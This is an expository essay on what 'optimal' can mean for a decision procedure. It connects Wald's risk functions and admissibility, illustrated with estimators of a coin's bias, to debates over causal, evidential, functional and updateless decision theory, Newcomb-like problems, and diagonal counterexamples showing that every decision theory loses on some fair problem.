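# What "optimal" can mean for an AI agent when no decision procedure is best on every problem

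## Risk functions, decision theories and the missing best rule

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a description of a problem, or a history of observations, and returns an act. Examples include a hospital's protocol for ordering scans and a program that steers a robot or trades shares. Usually no procedure is best in the sense of doing at least as well as every rival on every problem, so anyone who calls a procedure "optimal" needs to explain what the word means.

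Two groups of researchers have encountered this problem. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions under uncertainty, which statisticians have used to define several weaker standards for rules that cannot be best on every problem. Philosophers, and later AI researchers, have argued since 1969 about problems in which somebody predicts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs accordingly. They mostly ask which *decision theory*, or general account of rational choice, is correct. The statisticians' tools apply to that dispute better than one might expect, though with one important gap.

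### Wald's framework

Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gave the theory for discrete and for continuous data. Kasy (2022), in *Statistical decision theory*, illustrates its parts with a school system choosing a class size. The *state of the world*, which the decision maker does not know, is how pupils' results vary with class size. The *data* come from an experiment with classes of different sizes, and the possible *acts* are the class sizes the system could choose. A *loss* assigns a number to every pair of act and state, and smaller is better; for schools it might combine poor results with the cost of teachers. A statistical model gives the probability of each possible set of data in each state. A *decision rule* specifies an act for every possible set of data.

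Because the data are random, a rule can have many different losses in one and the same state. Wald's framework averages over the data and leaves the state alone. The *risk function* of a rule δ is its expected loss, given separately for each state t:

R(t, δ) = the expected value of L(δ(X), t) when the true state is t,

where X stands for the data and L for the loss. The result is a curve with one height for each state, so comparing two rules means comparing two curves. If one curve lies nowhere above the other and somewhere below it, the rule with the lower curve *dominates* the rule with the higher one.

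Dominance often can't rank two rules, because their risk curves cross. A rule is *admissible* if no available rule dominates it, and there are usually many admissible rules. A *Bayes rule* minimizes the average risk, weighted by a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the states. A *minimax* rule minimizes the highest risk across all states.

Kasy explains these ideas through an analogy with welfare economics. People correspond to states, and each person's utility corresponds to the risk in each state. Admissibility becomes Pareto efficiency, which means that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. The prior becomes a set of welfare weights, and minimax becomes a concern for the worst-off person alone. There is no more reason to expect one rule to have the lowest risk in every state than to expect one distribution of income to be best for every person.

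### Four ways to estimate a coin's bias

Take a coin that lands heads with unknown probability t. Someone tosses it 16 times, counts X heads and has to estimate t. The loss is the squared error, so an estimate of 0.6 for a fair coin costs 0.01. The state is t, the data are X, and the act is the estimate. An *estimator*, a formula that turns X into an estimate, plays the part of the decision rule. Here are four:

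- X/16, the observed proportion of heads
- 1/2, whatever the data
- (X+2)/20, the proportion after adding two imaginary heads and two imaginary tails
- (X+1)/18, the proportion after adding one of each

After 16 heads in a row they return 1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.944.

Under squared error, risk is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its systematic error, the gap between its average value and the truth. X/16 has no systematic error, so its risk is its variance, t(1−t)/16. That peaks at 1/64, or 0.0156, for a fair coin. The fixed guess of 1/2 has no variance and is all systematic error. Its risk is (t−1/2)², which is zero for a fair coin and 0.25 for a coin that always or never lands heads. For estimators of the form (X+a)/(n+a+b), Mackey, Kumar and Zhang (2015), in *STATS 300A Lecture 9*, derive a general formula, which for 16 tosses comes to

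[16t(1−t) + (a(1−t) − bt)²] / (16+a+b)².

With a = b = 2, the terms in t cancel, so the risk of (X+2)/20 is 4/400 = 0.01 for every coin. With a = b = 1, the risk is [1 + 12t(1−t)]/324, which rises from 0.0031 at t = 0 and t = 1 to 0.0123 at t = 1/2.

| Estimator | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | Worst case | Average over all t, equally weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X/16 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0131 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0104 |
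| 1/2 | 0.2500 | 0.0900 | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |
| (X+2)/20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| (X+1)/18 | 0.0031 | 0.0090 | 0.0109 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 | 0.0093 |

A different rule has the lowest risk in each of the four columns for a particular coin. The risk curves are symmetric around 1/2, so it is enough to look at coins that favour tails. Of the four rules, X/16 has the lowest risk for t below about 0.14, (X+1)/18 from there to about 0.25, (X+2)/20 from there to 0.4, and the fixed guess from 0.4 to 1/2.

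So none of the four dominates another, and no fifth estimator dominates any of them, though the reasons differ. An estimator that dominated the fixed guess would have to match its zero risk at t = 1/2. A fair coin can produce any count from 0 to 16, so that estimator would have to return 1/2 on every count, which would make it the fixed guess. (X+1)/18 is the only Bayes rule for the uniform prior, which treats all values of t as equally likely, and (X+2)/20 is the only Bayes rule for the Beta(2,2) prior, which leans towards values near 1/2. Mackey and colleagues prove that a unique Bayes rule is always admissible. Any rule that dominated it would have an average risk at least as low under that prior, so it would also be a Bayes rule and therefore the same rule.

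We can show that no other rule dominates X/16 by dividing the squared error by t(1−t), which gives more weight to errors about lopsided coins. At each t, this multiplies every rule's risk by the same factor, so it cannot change which of two rules has the lower risk there. Hoff (2013) notes in *Minimax estimation* that X/16 is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior under the rescaled loss. It is the only Bayes rule for that prior, so no other rule dominates it under the rescaled loss, and therefore none does under squared error.

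No estimator can be the best on every coin. Such an estimator would always have to return 1/2 to match the zero risk of a fixed guess of 1/2 on the fair coin, but it would also always have to return 0.3 to match a fixed guess of 0.3 on the coin with t = 0.3, and it can't do both. The argument works even though fixed guesses are poor estimators overall, because each is unbeatable on one coin.

Admissibility does not help much with the choice. Hoff plots three admissible estimators for ten tosses, each of which pulls the observed proportion towards a different guess, and asks the reader which one to use. The stricter standards select different estimators. (X+2)/20 is minimax because it is the Bayes rule for the Beta(2,2) prior, and any estimator with a worst case below 0.01 would have a lower average risk under that prior. Under the uniform prior, the best estimator is (X+1)/18, with an average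 risk of 0.00926, against 0.01 for (X+2)/20 and 0.0104 for X/16. A statistician who worries about the worst coin and one who considers all coins equally likely will therefore use different formulas, without either making a mistake.

Both verdicts also depend on the loss function. Under Hoff's rescaled loss, X/16 has a risk of 1/16 on every coin and becomes the minimax rule. Under log loss, which scores a forecast of the next toss by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, X/16 is not even admissible. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes with No Shame*, point out that after a run of nothing but heads it gives tails a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if the next toss is tails. Adding half a head and half a tail to the counts before taking the proportion gives a lower risk on every coin that can land both ways.

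The two estimators differ less with more data. With 16 tosses, the minimax estimator beats the observed proportion for every t between 0.2 and 0.8. With 10,000 tosses, it does so only for t between about 0.43 and 0.57, and its worst-case risk is only 2 percent lower.

### Newcomb's problem and the decision theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle that divides decision theorists, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in box B only if it forecast one-boxing. The contents of the box can no longer change. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor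 has been right 99 percent of the time.

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that two respectable principles conflict here. In either column, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet agents who take only box B nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

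An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. It computes the expected payoff of each act using ordinary probabilities conditional on that act. Given one-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given two-boxing, box B is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff, so an EDT agent takes one box.

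*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it causes. Let p be the probability that box B is full. The agent's choice has no causal influence on p, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of p. A CDT agent therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, in which case the agent gets $1,000.

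The two theories differ only in how they calculate one term in the formula for expected value, the probability of an outcome *if* the agent performs an act. EDT uses the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. CDT, in the formulation that Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act directly in a causal model, updates whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. The philosopher David Lewis reached the same theory differently. His agent lists the complete hypotheses about how things depend causally on its acts, and weights them by probabilities that are the same for every act.

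Newcomb's problem makes CDT look bad, and the *smoking lesion* problem does the same for EDT. In an imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 percent of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion, and so gives up $1,000 for nothing. (Some philosophers have refined EDT so that the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the same refinements make it two-box in Newcomb's problem.)

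The *logical decision theories* are designed to get the better result in both cases. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) introduced the first of them, TDT, which treats the decision maker as an abstract computation that may run in more than one place. An earlier post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the shortest statement of the theory, which is that an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of that computation, including the output of every other copy and simulation. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a later, more formal relative. A CDT agent imagines a change in its physical act, whereas an FDT agent imagines a change in the output of its decision function and in everything else that depends on that output.

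Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 though neither causes the other to do so. A good predictor's model of an agent is like the second calculator. When an FDT agent considers two-boxing, it considers a world in which its function also returns "two-box" in the predictor's model, so box B is probably empty. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box. EDT gives the same payoffs, but by different reasoning, as the smoking lesion problem shows. A lesion does not contain a model of the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent treats its risk of cancer as the same whether or not it smokes, and chooses to smoke.

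An agent using FDT needs to know what would change if a mathematical function returned something other than what it does, and nobody has a satisfactory general method for working that out. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph of these dependencies, and they call deriving one perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Dai (2009) introduced *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagines an AI that knows its own source code and asks what would happen in every program that calls this code on the same input if it returned one output rather than another. UDT differs from CDT and EDT in a problem called Counterfactual Mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Suppose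 the coin lands heads. A CDT or EDT agent refuses because paying would now only lose it $100, although before the toss it would have preferred to be an agent that pays, which is worth $4,950 on average. A UDT agent pays. The *updateless decision theory* reference entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, defines the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, a complete mapping from observations to acts, as judged by its prior beliefs.

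### From estimators to agents

A decision theory can now take the estimator's place, and a decision problem the place of the coin.

| Estimating a coin's bias | Choosing a decision theory |
|---|---|
| The unknown bias t | The decision problem the agent will meet |
| The count of heads | The description or observations the agent receives |
| The estimate | The act |
| The estimator | The decision theory, or policy |
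| Risk at t | Expected payoff on that problem, with the sign reversed |
| A prior over t | Weights on the problems |

On a graph of expected payoff by problem, the lines for CDT and EDT cross, because EDT is $979,000 ahead on Newcomb's problem and CDT is $1,000 ahead on the smoking lesion. FDT matches the better of the two on each problem, so in Wald's vocabulary it dominates both theories over the *problem class* that contains only these two problems. It would no longer dominate CDT if the class also included a problem on which an FDT agent does worse than a CDT agent.

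The LessWrong post *Which decision theory should we use?* reaches much the same view without the statistics, arguing that it makes sense to call one decision theory better than another only for certain classes of problems. It suggests that the relevant class is presumably the problems one is likely to meet in the real world, and asks whether anybody has a good formal account of that class, which in statistical terms would be a prior over problems.

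Some AI researchers already score agents in this way. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn from rewards, in a battery of environments. These environments can simulate the agent and respond to what it would hypothetically do. An agent's score is its weighted average performance over the battery. This is a Bayes risk with the sign reversed, and the choice of environments and weights serves as the prior.

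"Dominance" means two things in these literatures. When causal decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, they compare two *acts* within one problem and hold the contents of the box constant. In Wald's framework, dominance is a relation between two *procedures* over a whole class of problems. One can consistently hold that two-boxing is the dominant act in Newcomb's problem and that a procedure which two-boxes earns less there. Many causal decision theorists accept both claims and deny that the earnings settle which act is rational. From here on, "dominance" refers to the relation between procedures.

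### A coin does not respond to its estimator

The translation from statistics to agents is imperfect because a predictor's move can depend on the procedure the agent runs, while a coin's bias doesn't depend on the formula the statistician applies to the tosses.

CDT in effect ignores this difference. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent treats the contents of box B as a statistician treats t, as an unknown quantity with a probability that no choice of act can shift. This is correct for the physical contents at the moment of choice but wrong for the procedure as a whole, since agents with different procedures find different contents in the box. In the translation, t therefore has to correspond to the entire problem, including the predictor's method of filling the box, and not just to "Box B is full". Defined this way, Newcomb's problem is the same for everyone who faces it, even though the amount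 of money in box B may differ.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) formally models environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as its actions, and uses self-driving cars as an example. Suppose a car picks a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each morning. Other drivers can't tell which, so they treat it the same every day, and the records will probably favour careful driving. The manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off, so journeys take longer than the experiment suggested and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured the effect of individual careful acts, but not how other drivers would respond to a policy of always driving carefully.

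In ordinary models of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the agent's act and the state of the environment. Bell and colleagues let it also depend on the agent's policy, including the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability q, and the predictor knows q. One-boxing then earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 10q + 5, which is 5 more at every value of q. But the average reward of the policy is 5 + 5q, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes. Many standard learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the value of each act and choose the act with the highest estimate more and more often. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy at all, every act it still takes must be the best one given that policy. In this problem, the only such policy is to always two-box, which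 earns 5, while always one-boxing would earn 10.

Reinforcement learning theorists normally assume that the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the environment. Because this assumption can fail, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) evaluates whole policies, whereas many algorithms learn only the values of individual actions.

The definitions in Wald's framework still apply when a problem contains a predictor. Dominance, average risk and worst case require only a table of numbers, with a row for each procedure and a column for each problem, and such a table exists with or without a predictor. The theorems may not hold, because many of their proofs assume that a procedure affects the loss only through the act it returns.

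If a statistician tosses a private coin to decide which of two estimators to use, the risk of the combination is exactly the average of the two risks. Polson and Zantedeschi use this fact to prove that the set of achievable risks is convex, a step towards the complete class theorem, which ties admissible rules to Bayes rules. This averaging fails in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death will wait tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, wherever he predicts the traveller will be, and surviving is worth 10. A traveller who always stays in Damascus or always flees to Aleppo gets 0. In the formalisation by Bell and colleagues, where Death can predict the probabilities but not the toss, a traveller who tosses a fair coin to pick a city gets 5 on average, although both of the options being mixed are worth 0. A proof that relies on averaging therefore has to be changed before it applies to problems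 of this kind.

Whether it matters to plan ahead also depends on the problem. Kasy shows that a statistician can find a Bayes rule by choosing the whole rule in advance to minimise average risk, or by waiting for the data and then minimising expected loss given the data. Both methods give the same answer there, but they give different answers in Counterfactual Mugging. The best plan includes paying the $100 on heads, while an agent that waits to see heads and then calculates will keep the money. They differ because the payoff on tails depends on what the agent would do on heads, a dependence that is absent from the earlier coin example.

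Decision theories also specify less than estimators do. The estimator (X+2)/20 needs only the data to give an answer, but a decision theory also needs the agent's beliefs and its model of the situation, and these can change the act it selects. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent that starts out certain it will two-box does two-box, because it cannot condition on one-boxing, to which it gives probability zero. An FDT agent's choice similarly depends on its graph of logical dependencies. Each payoff in the table therefore depends on both a theory and a model, and either may be responsible for a bad score.

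Finally, the statistician does not know t, which is why no estimator is best on every coin. If the data revealed t exactly, an estimator that reported it would have zero risk everywhere. An agent that learns from experience is in a similar position, since its early observations fit many environments. But the agent in Newcomb's problem has read a full description of what it faces. If payoffs depended only on acts, a procedure that looked up the best act for each description would be best on every problem. So for agents that know the full problem, a best procedure can fail to exist only if payoffs also depend on the procedure itself.

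## Why every decision procedure loses on some problem

Anyone can make a decision theory lose by letting the payoffs depend on the theory itself. In 2012, the LessWrong user drnickbone gave an example called Discrimination in *Problematic Problems for TDT*. A predictor sets out the two boxes from Newcomb's problem, but puts $1,000,000 in box B unless it detects that the agent is running TDT. TDT agents can get at most $1,000, while all other agents can get $1,001,000.

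This is not evidence against TDT, because the trick works for or against any theory. One commenter on the post invented "Alphabetic Decision Theory", whose followers write down a description of each option and pick the one that comes first in the alphabet. They would easily do best if Omega paid them $1,000 and tortured everybody else. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post that defends FDT, adds that for every trickster who fills a box only for CDT agents, we can imagine another who fills it only for FDT agents.

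drnickbone wanted a *fair* problem, in which the reward depends only on what the agent chooses in that problem. The reward can't depend on how the agent reaches its choice, or on what it would choose in some other problem. The second condition rules out cases like Newcomb's Revenge, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the box for agents that would two-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and an FDT agent with $1,000, but only because of what each would have done in the ordinary problem.

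### Fair problems that TDT loses

In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega, who never lies, again sets out boxes A and B. Before the agent arrived, Omega simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. Omega tells the actual agent all this, but not what the simulated agent did, and does not try to predict what the actual agent will do.

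A TDT agent treats its own choice and the simulated agent's as the same choice, as it would in Newcomb's problem, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. A CDT or EDT agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. The boxes hold the same money for every agent, but the TDT agent gets $1,000 less. The gap could be much larger, since the argument works for any amount in box A up to $1,000,000.

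Changing TDT's recommendation wouldn't help. If TDT recommended two-boxing here, the simulated agent would two-box too, and TDT agents would get $1,000.

A trivial change to the program does help, at least in this one problem. Suppose two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, are identical except for a source-code comment giving each program's name, and Omega announces that it simulated Alice. Alice has to one-box. Bob can tell from the comment that it is not the simulated program, so it takes both boxes. But Omega could just as well have simulated Bob, and then Bob would lose $1,000. Commenters also worried that programs which treat a stray comment as a real difference would stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The commenter who proposed Alice and Bob thought a good enough algorithm could distinguish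 the two situations, because in the prisoner's dilemma each program faces a near-copy that is also facing a near-copy.

Another variant avoids the objection that Omega singles out TDT. Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails, and fills box B if the simulated agent one-boxes. TDT agents one-box and CDT agents two-box, so box B is full half the time. On average, TDT agents get $500,000 and CDT agents get $501,000.

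| | The other theory one-boxes | The other theory two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A theory that one-boxes gets | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| A theory that two-boxes gets | $501,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing is the better recommendation in this problem, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT makes an expensive mistake, but that mistake costs TDT agents $1,000 more than it costs CDT agents. Dominance doesn't depend on which theory made the mistake, so TDT can't dominate CDT over any class of problems that includes this one.

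Problem 1 doesn't work against every theory. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, that agent two-boxes, box B is empty, and nobody can get more than the $1,000 that CDT agents get. drnickbone's Problem 2 is more general. Omega sets out ten numbered boxes and lets the agent take one. Before the agent arrives, Omega runs simulations to find how likely a TDT agent is to take each box. It then puts $1,000,000 in the box that the TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie.

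The ten probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10, and no TDT agent can have more than a 10 percent chance of the money. It does best by picking a box at random with equal probabilities. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the TDT agent gets $100,000 on average. Any other agent can work this out, take box 1 and get $1,000,000. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent's chance falls to one in a thousand. The argument doesn't depend on how TDT works, so it also applies to any other theory whose probabilities Omega can calculate.

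### Skalse's general counterexample

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) turns this into a problem with two boxes. Let XDT be any decision theory. The agent may take either box but not both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows these rules. Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT) and asks what happens to an agent that follows XDT in it.

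| What XDT permits | Opaque box holds | XDT agent gets | Rival takes | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque box | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent box | $1,000 |

In the first two cases, the rival theory, which Skalse calls YDT, simply does the opposite of XDT and ends up $1,000 ahead. The third case also covers theories that tell the agent to randomise. If XDT permits any chance of taking the opaque box, the box is empty, so a rival that takes the transparent box for certain does at least as well as any XDT agent and better than some. An XDT agent might happen to take the transparent box as well, but following XDT is not enough to guarantee it. (Adding a special instruction for this problem only produces a new theory, XDT+, with a counterexample of its own.)

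These cases cover every possibility as long as XDT always permits at least one act, but some theories don't. Ratificationism, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, permits only acts that the agent would still endorse after learning that it was about to choose them, and some problems contain no such act. Skalse doesn't count a theory as satisfactory if it sometimes permits no act, and notes that a refined version of ratificationism always permits at least one.

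The construction can also handle a theory whose advice depends on the agent's prior D. The person setting up the boxes checks whether the theory permits agents with prior D to take the opaque box, and fills it accordingly. The resulting problem is designed against that theory combined with that prior.

Some philosophers object to Newcomb's problem because it requires someone who can predict the agent. In the problem here, whoever fills the boxes only has to compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if any agent can use XDT. They don't have to predict the agent or know which theory it follows, so they could fill the boxes before anyone has decided who will choose.

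This also rules out the standard defence of CDT. Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce can reply that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem only because the predictor gives them better options, and that two-boxing is still the right choice from the options each agent has. In DP(XDT), the contents of the boxes and the effects of taking each one are the same for every agent, so worse options can't explain the XDT agent's result.

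At least one attempt at a general counterexample relies on an unfair game. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a forum post about the logical decision theories, uses an ultimatum game, in which two players get nothing unless they agree on how to divide a sum. It argues that any agent will sometimes do worse than a "rock", a player whose demand is fixed. But as a reply points out, the opponent gives in to a demand for $9 from a rock and refuses the same demand from a reasoning agent. The game is therefore unfair, because the payoff depends directly on the agent's algorithm. By contrast, in Skalse's problem, a rock and an XDT agent that take the same box get the same money.

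In a *diagonal problem* such as DP(XDT), whoever sets up the problem works out what a given procedure does in it and rewards a different act. If we list procedures down the side of a table and their diagonal problems along the top, in the same order, each procedure's loss on its own problem falls on the table's diagonal.

### A proof in provability logic

Omega's announcement about simulating "this same problem" is itself part of the problem, so the simulated agent must hear it too. Omega then seems to need a simulation inside the simulation, and so on. Some of drnickbone's readers suspected an infinite regress, and one doubted that anyone could tell from an English description whether such a problem exists. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher on the foundations of decision theory, turned drnickbone's argument into a theorem, which settled the question for one precisely defined kind of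 agent.

Fallenstein treats the universe and the agent as two computer programs. The universe program can run the agent program to find out what it will do, as Omega does. If the agent program could also run the universe program, each might wait forever for the other to finish. So the agent can only read the universe's source code and try to prove statements about it, such as "if I take one box, I get $1,000,000".

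Provability logic is a convenient language for describing agents like this. It has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus the symbol □, where □φ means that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves φ. The system is known as GL, after Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, and *A primer on provability logic* collects the background results. Fallenstein's definitions are:

- A *modal agent* is a list of sentences, one for each act ("the agent takes act 1", and so on), where GL proves that exactly one of them is true.
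- A *modal universe* is a similar list with one sentence for each outcome, ranked from best to worst.
- A *modal decision problem* is a universe with a slot for an agent.
- A *modal decision theory* is an agent with a slot for a universe. The slot may appear only inside □, since the agent can ask what is provable about the universe but can't run it.

With two acts and two outcomes, a single sentence can stand for each list. Let *a* mean "the agent takes act 1", so that the agent takes act 2 if *a* is false, and let *u* mean "the better outcome occurs". A problem is then a formula P(a), and a theory is a formula T(u). When an agent using T faces P, its act A has to satisfy

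A ↔ T(P(A)),

where ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. In words, the agent takes act 1 exactly when T selects act 1 for a universe that contains this very agent. The regress has become an equation with A on both sides.

Some equations of this sort, such as "A is true exactly when A is false", have no solution. But "A is true exactly when A is not provable" has one, as Gödel showed, and the fixed-point theorem for GL extends this to every equation in which A appears on the right only inside □. The theorem also guarantees that any two solutions are provably equivalent. Since T uses its slot only inside □, it selects exactly one act in every modal problem.

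Fairness becomes a formula too. A problem is fair, or *extensional*, if agents that take the same act get the same outcome:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Fallenstein then builds what the theorem calls an "evil" problem, which gives the better outcome to any agent that acts differently from T. The first step is to find T's own act, B, by solving

B ↔ T(¬(B ↔ B)).

The second step is to define the problem as

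P(a) = ¬(a ↔ B),

so the better outcome occurs exactly when the agent's act differs from B. To see that B really is T's act in this problem, replace *a* with B. P(B) is ¬(B ↔ B), so the equation for B now reads B ↔ T(P(B)), which is the condition that T's act has to satisfy. The agent using T therefore takes the act that P penalises. A rival that does the opposite of B gets the better outcome.

The problem is provably fair because *a* appears in P only outside □. B is the same sentence whichever agent is in the slot, so by propositional logic, if two agents take the same act, either both match B or neither does. A problem containing □a might not be fair, since the outcome could depend on whether the agent's act is *provable*, and two agents can take the same act even if only one of them provably does so.

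No option available to an agent using T gets the better outcome. The formula ¬(B ↔ B) is a contradiction, so Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not get that outcome. The same construction works for any larger number of acts and outcomes. It covers every modal decision theory, including the modal version of UDT, although Fallenstein also proved that this version is optimal in a weaker sense.

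### Does the winner just know more?

A commenter on Fallenstein's theorem, who had proposed a standard of optimality for UDT, argued that losses like these are not a defect in UDT. To beat a UDT agent in such a problem, a CDT agent first has to work out what the UDT agent does, so it needs more time to think. It would not be surprising if an agent with eleven years to think beat one with ten. The commenter therefore favoured a more even contest, in which the UDT agent learns its competitor's choice before making its own. The UDT agent can then copy the CDT agent and get the same payoff.

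The same commenter then found a counterexample. In it, Omega simulates a UDT agent that has just learned that the CDT agent two-boxes, and fills box B only if this simulated agent one-boxes. The real UDT agent has the same information as the simulated one, so the two make the same choice, and the real agent one-boxes for $1,000,000. The CDT agent still takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Giving UDT agents the extra information doesn't help if Omega also gives it to the simulated agent.

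In Problem 1, Omega makes the same announcement to everyone, but only agents other than the TDT agent can conclude from it that they are not the simulated agent. Some of drnickbone's readers considered this a hidden unfairness that the usual definition misses, but the other agents can draw that conclusion only because they run a different theory.

The point about computing time doesn't work against Skalse's problem either, because the winner there doesn't need to compute anything. Whatever XDT permits, either "always take the opaque box" or "always take the transparent box" earns at least as much as any XDT agent, and more than at least one agent that XDT's advice allows. The winning rule is no more sensible than XDT. It happens to suit the problem, just as a fixed guess of 0.3 happens to suit a coin that lands heads 30 percent of the time. One commenter on drnickbone's post imagined an agent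 that always does the opposite of what a traditional rationalist would do, so it one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but also takes the smaller piece of cake. The diagonal argument proves that another procedure beats XDT on one problem, but that procedure may do very poorly on most others.

### Does it help to randomise?

A private coin toss helps in simple diagonal problems, as it did in Death in Damascus. Suppose Omega simulates an agent once, puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent didn't choose, and then lets the real agent pick. An agent that tosses a coin wins half the time, and nobody else can do better, since the money is equally likely to be in either box. People pick the combination for a safe at random for the same reason. The commenter on Fallenstein's theorem thought hidden randomness made an optimal decision theory at least somewhat plausible again.

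The ten boxes are there to defeat this escape. A TDT agent that chooses each box with equal probability still loses to anyone who takes box 1, because the tie-breaking rule puts the money there. If the agent takes box 1 slightly more often to exploit the rule, the money moves to box 2. Because such a tiny change in the probabilities can move the money, Omega needs to know them exactly, perhaps from the agent's source code. Frequencies from a finite number of simulations would vary by chance, so the money wouldn't reliably be in box 1.

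The commenter wondered whether a jump of this kind is necessary, and in one sense it is. If there are finitely many acts and the expected payoff of each act varies continuously with the simulated agent's probabilities, there is always some way of randomising that no rival can beat, though it may still be a bad choice. Its existence follows from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is also the usual way to prove that games have Nash equilibria.

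For example, suppose an agent can take either $1 or an envelope. The envelope holds $100 if a simulated XDT agent took the $1, and $2 if the simulated agent took the envelope. Let p be the probability that an XDT agent takes the $1. Its average payoff is

−98p² + 97p + 2,

which is highest at p = 97/196, just under a half, where it is about $26. A rival that always takes the envelope then gets $50.50. XDT can make sure that no rival beats it, but only by telling its followers always to take the envelope, in which case everybody gets $2. An agent would surely rather have $26 and lose to somebody than have $2 and lose to nobody.

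Skalse's problem doesn't need a jump at an exact tie, because the opaque box is empty if XDT permits *any* chance of taking it. Followers of a theory that requires tossing a fair coin between the boxes get $500 on average, while a rival who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

### Do the two agents face the same problem?

Skalse also considers the reply that XDT could be right even though YDT earns more. XDT's followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one, which seems a good reason to recommend the transparent box. But YDT agents are hardly making a mistake when they take the opaque box and collect $2,000. If both are right, then the rational choice in this problem depends on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse finds it unclear how to spell that out, and suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face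 different problems.

An XDT agent that knows it follows XDT can draw different conclusions from its own act than a YDT agent can, so the two assign different probabilities to the contents of the box given each choice. Skalse distinguishes three kinds of equivalence to decide whether they still face the same problem. Two situations are *physically* equivalent if they have the same states, acts, consequences and utilities, *experientially* equivalent if the agents make the same observations before choosing, and *epistemically* equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

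XDT and YDT agents in DP(XDT) are in physically and experientially equivalent situations, but not epistemically equivalent ones. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, the impossibility argument fails, because the two agents never face the same problem, so neither can outperform the other on it.

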